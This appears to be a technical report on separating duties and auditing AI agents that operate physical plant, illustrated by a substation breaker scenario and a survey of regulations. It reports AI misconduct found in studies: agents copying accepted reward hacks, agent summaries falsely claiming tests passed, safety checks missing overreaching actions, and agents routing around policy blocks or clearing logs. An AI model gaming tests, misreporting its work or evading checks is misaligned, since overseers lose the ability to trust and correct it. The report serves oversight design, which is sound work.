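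Having a different model check the work often helps, but the checker's skill may matter as much as its difference from the writer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checks across model families improved results more than self-checks or checks within a family. The gain shrank as the models' answers became more alike. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one review by the writer's model and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer's model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model's skill could explain the gain.

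Models do much worse when the writer's own tests have missed the errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review finished changes to real software projects, half of them wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes.

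Telling agents when their work has failed a separate check can help them correct it. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 requests, each building on the previous work, and checked every result with tests the agents could not see. Agents working alone completed 51% of the series. They completed 59% when they received one "verification failed" message after each failed request and had one chance to repair the work. In a further test with two models, telling agents once which tests had failed helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

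The checker should ignore the agent's justification for an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Adding these made the check worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. Without them, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, but an operator can give the checker data from a trusted source to verify such details.

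In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. If an approval specified the exact breaker command, the check would not have to infer consent.

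### Agents that copy accepted cheating

An approver that shares a workspace with the agents it checks can influence them through its decisions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such effects in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass.

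When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without such labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Agents still copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the record still displayed the rejected ones, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A teammate's warning worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents who received a warning, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record already marked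 it as accepted.

Vaid's experiments on copying by workers show that an approver can reject a bad proposal and still leave an example for other agents to follow. If the substation's shared log recorded a command that had gone through without a crew check, the load agent might learn to skip the check. An approver that read the same log might treat the case as a precedent, but Vaid did not test whether approvers become more lenient when they see accepted cheats.

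The approver should therefore have its own workspace, and agents should not see one another's rejected proposals. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected work stops the copying, but recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. Starting each task with a new agent may also help. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

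Other models and tasks may give different results. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### A model, a rule, a simulation or a person

The second party does not have to be another language model.

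| Second party | Independence from the agent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | Partial, and hard to know without testing | Shared misconceptions and deceptive text |
| Fixed rule | High, if its facts come from elsewhere | Anything its authors did not foresee |
| Physical simulation | High, if it uses its own measurements | Errors in its model of the equipment, and anything outside that model |
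| Person | Often high, but lower after reading the agent's explanation | Rare errors among many routine requests |

A rule that blocks a breaker from closing while a crew is registered on the line applies no matter how persuasive the agent's email is. Ghanem regards coverage as the main weakness of such tools. This rule, for example, does not protect a crew that forgot to register.

A simulation can calculate whether the northern line would overload after the switching, and a language model's misreading cannot affect its equations. The simulation can still repeat the agent's mistake if both take breaker 4's position from the same outdated database. It also cannot account for a crew unless someone has included crews in the simulation.

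Human reviewers can make mistakes nearly independently of an automatic check and still catch few of the dangerous commands it misses. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those and missed the other 110. They would have missed about 100 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so the correlation was only about 0.09. A more attentive engineer would catch more, particularly one who forms a view before seeing the machine's verdict. Ghanem recommends that order because reading the verdict first can lead a reviewer to repeat the machine's mistake.

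The distributor could check a breaker command against its fixed rules, then run the simulation, and leave the approval to Ruiz. A second model would be most useful for reading material that the rules and the simulation cannot interpret, such as a contractor's email mentioning a crew that has not registered. The model should be able to refuse a command or refer it to Ruiz, but not approve one, so that its errors could delay a safe command but could not by themselves release a dangerous one. Its false alarms would still need to be rare, because a checker as strict as some of those in Cuadron and Gupta's study would hold up about half of the correct commands while the transformer kept heating.

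## Audit records that the acting agent cannot change

Suppose the executor opens breaker 3 at 9:37 and 212 customers lose power. An investigator has to establish who asked for the work, which task grant applied, what the agent proposed, who approved it, what ran and what changed on the network. An ordinary program log might contain only the command and the time. An audit trail, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, also links technical events to the owners and approvals behind them. For breaker 3, it might look like this:

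| Question | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Ruiz, task 31 | Service that issues grants |
| Which grant applied? | Read sensors, propose one command each for breakers 3 and 4, until 11:00 | Service that issues grants |
| What did the agent propose? | Load agent, 9:31: open breaker 3, fingerprint 41ab | Policy gate |
| What did the gate check? | Breaker 4 closed, according to a 9:30 reading | Policy gate |
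| Who approved it? | Okafor, 9:36, approval 207, fingerprint 41ab | Policy gate |
| What ran? | Open breaker 3, 9:37:04, fingerprint 41ab, use 1 of 1 | Executor |
| What changed? | Breaker 3 open at 9:37:05, 212 customers without power | Network monitoring system |

Ruiz started the task, so a second engineer, Okafor, approved the command. The matching fingerprints show that the executor ran exactly what Okafor approved. If the monitoring system also recorded breaker 4 opening at 9:34, the likely cause is that the gate relied on an outdated reading. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also proposes recording whether each check used a fixed rule or a model. An investigator can rerun a fixed rule on the same facts and expect the same answer.

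The log should also include refusals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the policy.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log doesn't record when approvals were given, an auditor can't tell whether they came before the commands. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the auditor should then call the case undecidable and name the missing record. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have been given and its record lost.

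### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Coding agents usually finish a job by writing a summary of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared 5,115 of these summaries with logs of what the agents did. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Any summary must omit most actions, but some also made claims that the log did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. The further agents had departed from their plans, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of the work. A load agent that planned to confirm breaker 4's position but didn't might therefore report that it had.

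A log of the agent's actions is better evidence, but it usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and calls its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Such records can be wrong even without an attack. In 19 of 28 runs, a widely used harness called SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies without saving the replies or the rejections.

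Careful reading often misses such gaps. When Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records, one leading model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. The researchers made the second record from outside the harness, logging its traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test, using rules set beforehand, had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so operators should expect to spend time adjusting the comparison. The tasks were also limited to programming and lasted at most seven minutes.

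The second record should cover what happened as well as what the model received. In another test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of the model's traffic also showed a pass. The log of programs that had run exposed all eleven cases. At the substation, a position sensor on the breaker could do the same job, provided its readings reach the log without passing through the agent's software.

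### A hash chain with three entries

Separate writers make it harder to record a false account, while a hash chain helps reveal changes made later. Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, each new fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint, a sequence number and the entry's contents:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ r_i)$$

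Here $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. With short, invented fingerprints, part of the breaker 3 log might be:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load agent proposes opening breaker 3 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Okafor approves | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Executor opens breaker 3 | b05a | 29f4 |

If Okafor later changes the name in entry 2 to Ruiz, anyone who recomputes that entry's fingerprint will get e3d8 instead of b05a, which exposes the change. Okafor could replace b05a with e3d8 in entry 2, but e3d8 would not match the previous fingerprint stored in entry 3. Okafor would have to update the stored fingerprint too and recompute entry 3's own fingerprint, which would change from 29f4 to, say, 5f70.

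After that, the whole chain verifies again. Someone who controls all of it can alter past entries, and only a person who kept a copy of 29f4 will notice. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

A hash chain also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness. They then made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the chain still verified in all 28.

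Protecting a log from changes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for protecting agents' logs, expressly excludes such events from its guarantees. Zhao proves that this gap is unavoidable when the agent's side writes the only record. For example, an agent might open breaker 3 with approval one morning. On another morning, it might do the same, then open breaker 5 without approval and leave that out of the log. The log would be identical on both mornings, so no check of the log alone could tell them apart.

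Disproving a claim about an agent is easier than confirming it. For example, the claim "an engineer approved every breaker command in November" is false if even one command is missing from a complete list of approvals. Confirming the claim requires an independent record of every breaker command that month.

### Outside copies and write-once storage

The usual defence against a rewritten chain is to send its latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside the operator's control. If the distributor does this every ten minutes, only changes to entries added since the last fingerprint was sent can go undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses several places to keep these fingerprints, including timestamping services and public logs. It warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator runs the log alone.

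The outside party can also check the log itself. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a log that auditors can check without trusting its keeper, who must prove to them that a given entry is still there and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw earlier.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) shows how to prevent an attacker who takes over a machine from reading earlier log entries or changing them undetected. The machine replaces its secret key as it writes entries and erases the old one, so the attacker cannot forge earlier entries. The attacker can still write false entries after taking over.

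Storage can also protect audit records. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, includes keeping the records on a physically separate system and writing them to hardware that cannot overwrite them. The separate system is meant to keep a break-in at the audited system from also compromising its records, according to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*. A recordable disc qualifies as hardware that cannot overwrite records, but a USB drive with a write-protect switch does not, according to the NIST guidance on myctrl.tools.

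Permanent audit records are a problem for a hospital that must eventually erase patients' details. *aiAuthZ* solves this by chaining fingerprints of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. The hospital can then erase the details and still verify that each decision took place.

### Entries lost when several programs write at once

Logs can also lose entries through ordinary programming faults. In the study of the policy gate and executor described earlier, Jing had several programs write to the same log simultaneously:

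| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 broken lines in the log. The system skipped unreadable lines without warning, so only a separate check would have found them. The log was complete when only one program wrote at a time, so a test under light load would have missed the fault.

Jing addressed the lost entries with a file lock, which makes each program wait its turn, and by forcing each entry onto the disk before continuing. Losses fell to zero in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay should hardly matter for a breaker command that an engineer spends minutes reviewing, but it could for a system that logs thousands of sensor readings a second.

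Programs must add entries to a hash chain one at a time. If two programs read the same fingerprint as the latest and each add an entry after it, the chain splits and the log appears altered even though nobody has tampered with it. Giving the gate, the executor and the monitoring system separate logs reduces this problem and gives the auditor independent records to compare. The executor should write one entry before it sends a command and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, the missing second entry shows that the command may not have been completed.

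Long logs can slow the safeguards that rely on them. The executor in Jing's system searches the log to check an approval. In a 50,000-line log, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. A few hundred decisions a day would produce a log of that length within a month or two.

### Keeping the audit role separate

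The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete log entries wait until a person has reviewed it. Under those rules, the patching agent in their example could not have cleared the firewall logs, and a reviewer would have seen that installing an update did not require clearing them. NIST's catalogue also includes an option to require two people to authorise deleting or moving any audit records.

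Agents should not treat the log as a source of permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers repeatedly added an agent's own log lines to the history from which it built its memory. The agent created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the rate of legitimate actions fell by 14.3 points.

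Much of the routine audit can be a comparison of lists. Let $M$ be the breaker movements that the monitoring system recorded, $X$ the commands that the executor recorded and $A$ the approved commands. If every movement came from an approved command, then

$$M \subseteq X \subseteq A$$

A command in $X$ but not in $A$ ran without a recorded approval. A movement in $M$ but not in $X$ needs investigation, but it may have a legitimate cause. For example, protection relays open breakers automatically when they detect a fault.

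Audit findings should affect what an agent is allowed to do while it is still working. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The auditor could be allowed to suspend a task grant but not to issue or extend one. A mistaken or compromised auditor could then stop work but not start a dangerous command.

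### Volume, causes and late findings

Storing the records usually costs little. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses an illustrative figure of 512 bytes per event, so a run with a thousand events produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The distributor's 400 daily requests, at seven entries each, would need only about 1.4 megabytes, but reading them at ten seconds per entry would take a person nearly eight hours. *LEDGER* (2026), a tool that links an agent's conclusions to the recorded evidence for them, is motivated by the same problem, that longer and more complex sessions take more work to reconstruct.

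Work that passes through several agents is harder to trace. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the task or how the add-on came to be involved. Including the task number and the requesting party in every entry would preserve these links. Even a complete log may not identify one party at fault. In the pumping-station example, it would show that the station lost power after two proper approvals.

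The log may also leave the agent's reasons uncertain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point to earlier studies in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. An investigator should therefore treat a saved explanation as the agent's claim and test it where possible. If the agent attributed its proposal to an outdated maintenance note, the investigator could remove the note, keep the other inputs the same, and see whether the proposal changes. This would take several runs, because an agent may act differently on identical inputs. Similarly, an approval record shows that someone used Okafor's account to approve the command, but not what Okafor understood.

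The most serious limit of an audit is that it happens after the action. An audit at 9:45 could stop the agent from opening another breaker, but it could not undo the harm to a patient whose breathing machine stopped at 9:37. If the agent had closed a breaker on a line where a crew was working, even an immediate audit would have come too late. Much of what an auditor compares is available before the command runs. If the executor had read breaker 4's position again at 9:37, it could have refused to open breaker 3. In feasibility tests that Nian and colleagues report, checking each action beforehand and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

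## What governments and regulators require

Operators are mostly following good advice rather than a requirement when they protect their logs, issue a separate grant for each task and send every breaker command to an engineer. The compulsory rules for electricity, nuclear power and medicines predate AI agents, and the European Union's duties for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027.

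Laws and regulations bind everyone they cover. Some technical standards are also binding because a regulator has approved them and can fine companies that break them. Guidance is voluntary unless a contract requires it, but after an accident an investigator may ask why a company ignored it.

### Advice from six security agencies

The most specific advice on agents is voluntary. It comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies released on 1 May. The guidance tells developers to build separation of duties into an agent system by defining roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, with clear boundaries between them. It doesn't describe the roles further. At the substation, the orchestrator would probably plan the work, the reader would collect sensor data and email, and the actuator would be the executor.

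The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. They don't define "moderate" or "high", and they don't require the approving agents to differ in model, data or credentials. Two copies of one model could therefore meet the recommendation for moderate stakes and still miss the same errors.

Much of the agencies' advice on permissions matches task-based authorisation. They want privileged or high-impact actions to use just-in-time credentials, which are issued only when needed. They say an agent should not change its own privileges, and should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Agents should have no write access to logs. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval.

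The agencies also want a permission check on every request. In one hypothetical case, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up, including through a scheduling add-on that nobody has properly reviewed. An attacker takes over the add-on. Because the agent still relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

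The same document advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with a procedure for approving high-stakes actions, or with the agencies' observation that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. The procedure is most likely a backstop. A routine task can lead to a dangerous step, and the agencies want human controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to something riskier by itself.

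A distributor that followed this advice strictly could let an agent summarise maintenance notes, but probably not propose breaker commands. The agencies ask operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't explain whether safeguards can move a task into a lower class. The distributor might argue that a proposal is low-risk because an engineer must approve it and a separate executor must send it. That argument is weak for a line where people may be working, since engineers sometimes approve bad proposals.

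The restriction may not be permanent, because the agencies attribute their caution to immature security practices, evaluations and standards. They recommend widening an agent's access in stages as evidence accumulates. They also suggest first asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

### NIST's controls on duties, approvals and logs

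NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is compulsory for US federal agencies' own systems. A private utility can choose to use it, or may have to under a contract. NIST groups many of the controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Three of its controls cover the main parts of separation of duties:

| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines that include it |
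|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify which duties of individuals need separating, and set access permissions to match | Moderate and high |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two approvals for the commands or actions it chooses | None |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert someone if these occur | Low, moderate and high |

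Under AC-5, the organisation decides which duties conflict. The one firm example in NIST's explanation is that staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit. For the distributor, this would mean that whoever issues task grants does not manage the log.

Of NIST's controls, AC-3(2) is the closest to a two-key lock, because it requires two authorised people to approve an action. It is optional even for the most critical federal systems, unless an agency chooses to require it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but this would achieve little if the approvers were copies of one model. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

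AU-9's optional additions include the write-once storage and two-person deletion described earlier. A third lets only a small group of privileged users manage logging, and a fourth gives some of those users read-only access. An agent can meet these restrictions as easily as a person can, because they limit what an account may do.

The other two controls are worded more specifically for people. AC-5 covers the duties of individuals, and NIST explains AC-3(2) as approval by two authorised individuals, whereas its least-privilege control explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users. NIST's explanation of AC-5 also mentions separating roles, so an assessor might accept an agent in one of those roles. An assessor would have less basis for accepting an agent as one of the two approvers under AC-3(2).

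NIST could settle the matter in an overlay, a version of the catalogue adapted to one kind of system. An overlay can select or modify controls, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes overlays for AI systems, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together, where the agents in both cases have limited human supervision.

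NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, includes neither agent overlay. It offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, released that January. The October update changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, which does not affect the controls, because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

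NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published their draft concept paper on 5 February 2026, and NIST took comments until 2 April. Besides authorisation, the paper covers delegation, auditing and non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who took an action. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026), the comments would help NIST decide whether to run a demonstration project.

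By November NIST was planning a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, according to the announcement of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which also mentions more than 600 formal responses. For now, an operator has the general catalogue but no NIST text that explains how to apply it to agents.

### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, usually called NERC CIP. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, which makes them mandatory for the companies they cover. They protect the bulk power system, which is mostly high-voltage transmission and larger power stations, so they exclude many local distribution substations.

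CIP-004 covers access to the more important systems. The company must authorise electronic access according to need. It must check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation record, and at least every 15 months that each account's privileges are still necessary. When an employee leaves, the company has 24 hours to remove their remote access.

CIP-004's review intervals suit people who hold a post for years. If the load agent received a new two-hour grant for every task, it could work through hundreds of grants between two quarterly checks. CIP-004 allows such short grants, but a company can also comply while giving an account standing permissions for more than a year.

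CIP-004 is written for people. Before granting anyone access, a company must confirm their identity, check seven years of their criminal history and train them. These requirements do not make sense for an agent. A company can apply them to the engineers who configure and supervise the agent, but that does not test whether the agent itself is reliable.

CIP-010 covers changes to a system's configuration, such as new software, security patches or open network ports. The company has to authorise and document each change, consider beforehand which security controls it might affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For the most critical systems, it normally tests the change first. The standard doesn't require the approver to be a different person from the one who proposed the change.

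CIP-010 covers configuration changes, not ordinary operation. It applies when an agent installs a patch on a control-room computer, because the patch changes the computer's configuration. Opening a breaker doesn't change the configuration, so a company could comply with CIP-010 without requiring anyone to approve the command.

The rules on remote access do not clearly cover AI agents. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication and an intermediate computer for interactive remote access, which NERC defines as access that a person initiates, excluding communication between systems. An agent that logs in from outside and uses the same screens as an engineer behaves like a person but is software. If the company classifies the agent's sessions as communication between systems, the multi-factor requirement may not apply, although other restrictions on network traffic would. Treating the sessions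 as if a person had opened them would be safer.

Another mandatory NERC standard requires transmission companies to staff real-time operating positions in their control rooms with operators who hold a valid certificate. An agent cannot hold that certificate, so a company could not staff the position with an agent alone, but a certified operator may use an agent's advice.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the strictest assumption that the operator is human. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Automatic systems can shut a reactor down without human action, but engineers design and test them for that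 specific function.

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, requires power-reactor companies to provide "high assurance" that they protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response against cyber attack. They must also evaluate any modification to those systems before making it. The regulation does not prescribe a particular separation of duties.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 gives more detail and adapts many of NIST's controls, including least privilege and separation of functions. The guide is voluntary, because a company can propose another way to meet the regulation. But once the NRC has approved a company's cyber security plan and made it a condition of the licence, the company must follow the plan.

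The guide also describes a network in which data can flow out of the most protected levels but not back in. An agent on the business network could read exported temperatures and pressures but would have no path for sending commands to the plant. For a reactor, this restriction is more useful than an approval rule because it still works if the agent has been misled.

These rules may change because a May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations. A company planning to use agents should check the current text.

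### Medicines

21 CFR Part 11, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the binding rule on electronic records and signatures in US medicine manufacturing. It applies when a company keeps FDA-required records electronically. The company has to limit access to authorised individuals, check that steps happen in the permitted order where that matters, and keep a time-stamped audit trail. Changing a record must not hide the earlier version. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would generally not enforce Part 11's own audit-trail requirement, but other rules still require many of the same records.

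The signature rules make it difficult for an agent to sign records. Each signature must belong to one individual, and the company must verify that person's identity before allowing them to use it. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. Where staff sign with a password, the company must ensure that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together.

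If a quality manager gave an agent their password so it could approve batches overnight, the records would show a valid signature that the manager never made. An agent can prepare the record and point out missing data, but the manager has to sign it.

A related FDA regulation, 21 CFR 211.68, explicitly covers automation. Certain production steps, including weighing ingredients, normally need one person to do the work and a second to check it. Automated equipment can satisfy this requirement if it is routinely checked under a written programme and one person checks that it performed the operation properly.

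The FDA did not extend this allowance to the master production record, which sets out how to make the medicine. One person must prepare and sign that record, and a second must independently check and sign it. The distinction is sensible because software can repeat a measurement reliably, but a mistake in the master record could affect every batch.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and requires "high-risk" systems to meet its main safety duties. These include AI that its provider intends as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals are not on that list, but the Act can cover medical AI through the rules on medical devices.

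*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the European Union's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

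The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view. The Commission published them on 19 May, about two months before the new definition became law. They cover AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, but not systems that only inform staff or optimise performance. They also restrict the category to AI used by operators that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system would fall outside the category if a company without that designation used it.

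The load agent could fall into either of the draft's categories. Moving load to reduce costs optimises the network, whereas moving it to stop a transformer from overheating protects equipment from physical damage. In both cases, the wrong breaker command could kill someone, so the amended law's wording on failure probably covers the agent, however its provider describes it, if the distributor has been designated as critical.

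The draft's electricity examples leave the question open. They count AI as high-risk if it monitors a grid's load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures for anomalies, but not if it forecasts demand while other systems handle the core safety functions. The draft is less clear about maintenance. Its general list includes AI that detects worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, but its gas example excludes a tool that predicts when pipelines need maintenance, because independent safety systems remain in operation.

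Under the draft, adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose also count as one system, so the distributor could not avoid the Act by dividing the load agent into a planner, a checker and an executor that each looked harmless. An AI system that supervises another safety system can itself be a safety component, so a checking agent may qualify. AI used solely for cyber security is not a safety component.

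The Act allows exemptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects these exemptions to be of little use in critical infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than prepare someone else's work.

### Logging, oversight and dates in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and let the operator monitor the system. The provider and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act's logging article does not specifically require a separate party to write the log or a hash chain to protect it, so an operator could meet that article with a record written entirely by the agent's own software.

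*Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to design the system so that human beings can oversee it. The operator must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these people be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A button that only cut off the substation agent's software might not be enough, because it could leave the switching half finished.

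The Act requires confirmation by at least two people only before an operator acts on an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, and that rule has exceptions. The Act has no equivalent rule for breaker commands and does not require a person to approve every action.

The July amendments delayed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force are:

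| Date | Systems affected |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Private operators may have longer still, because the duties don't apply to a system already on the market before its starting date until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to the type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit in November 2027 could keep selling identical units afterwards. However, agents often have their underlying AI model replaced, which could count as a significant change. An operator that relies on the exemption should settle with its provider whether an update would count as such a change before accepting it.

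Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the reference to the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the Act's quality-management requirements. The presumption does not cover logging or human oversight. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines on classification by the end of 2026.

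### Whether an agent may approve

The rules for reactor controls and medicine signatures clearly require a person to act. Elsewhere, the requirement often depends on whether an agent is a party or a tool. If Ruiz asks the load agent to draft a breaker command and then approves it, most of these rules do not specify whether that counts as one party or two.

The American rules and the international guidance count approvers differently. Let $a$ be the number of agents that approve an action and $h$ the number of people. Taking "multi-agent" to mean at least two agents, the six agencies' advice for high stakes is

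$$a \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad h \geq 1$$

NIST's dual authorisation, as NIST explains it, is

$$h \geq 2$$

Two agents and Ruiz meet only the first condition, while two engineers working without agents meet only the second. An operator would need two agents and two engineers to satisfy both for the same command, and few control rooms could manage that for every command on a busy night.

NERC's CIP-010 requires the company to authorise configuration changes but does not specify who must do so. The wording does not settle whether an agent can authorise routine patches under a policy that a manager has signed. A company might argue that it can. An auditor might reply that the agent only applied the manager's decision, and ask whether the manager had considered that particular patch.

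The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. It apparently allows a second agent to approve individual breaker commands if trained people can still oversee, override and stop the system. But oversight has to be effective, and a person who learns of a command only after the breaker has moved cannot prevent the harm. Regulators could reasonably conclude that effective oversight requires human approval before any command that can injure someone within seconds, although the Act does not explicitly require this.

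Until regulators or NIST's overlays settle these questions, the safest course is to count only people towards any required number of approvers. An agent's approval can be an additional check. Whoever set an agent's task should not count as an independent approver of its proposals.

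## Physical plant: deadlines, emergencies and a worked example

Conditions in a plant keep changing while a person decides whether to approve a command. If a transformer is overheating, the delay can damage it and black out a district. An operator therefore has to plan for refusals and late approvals as carefully as for bad commands.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

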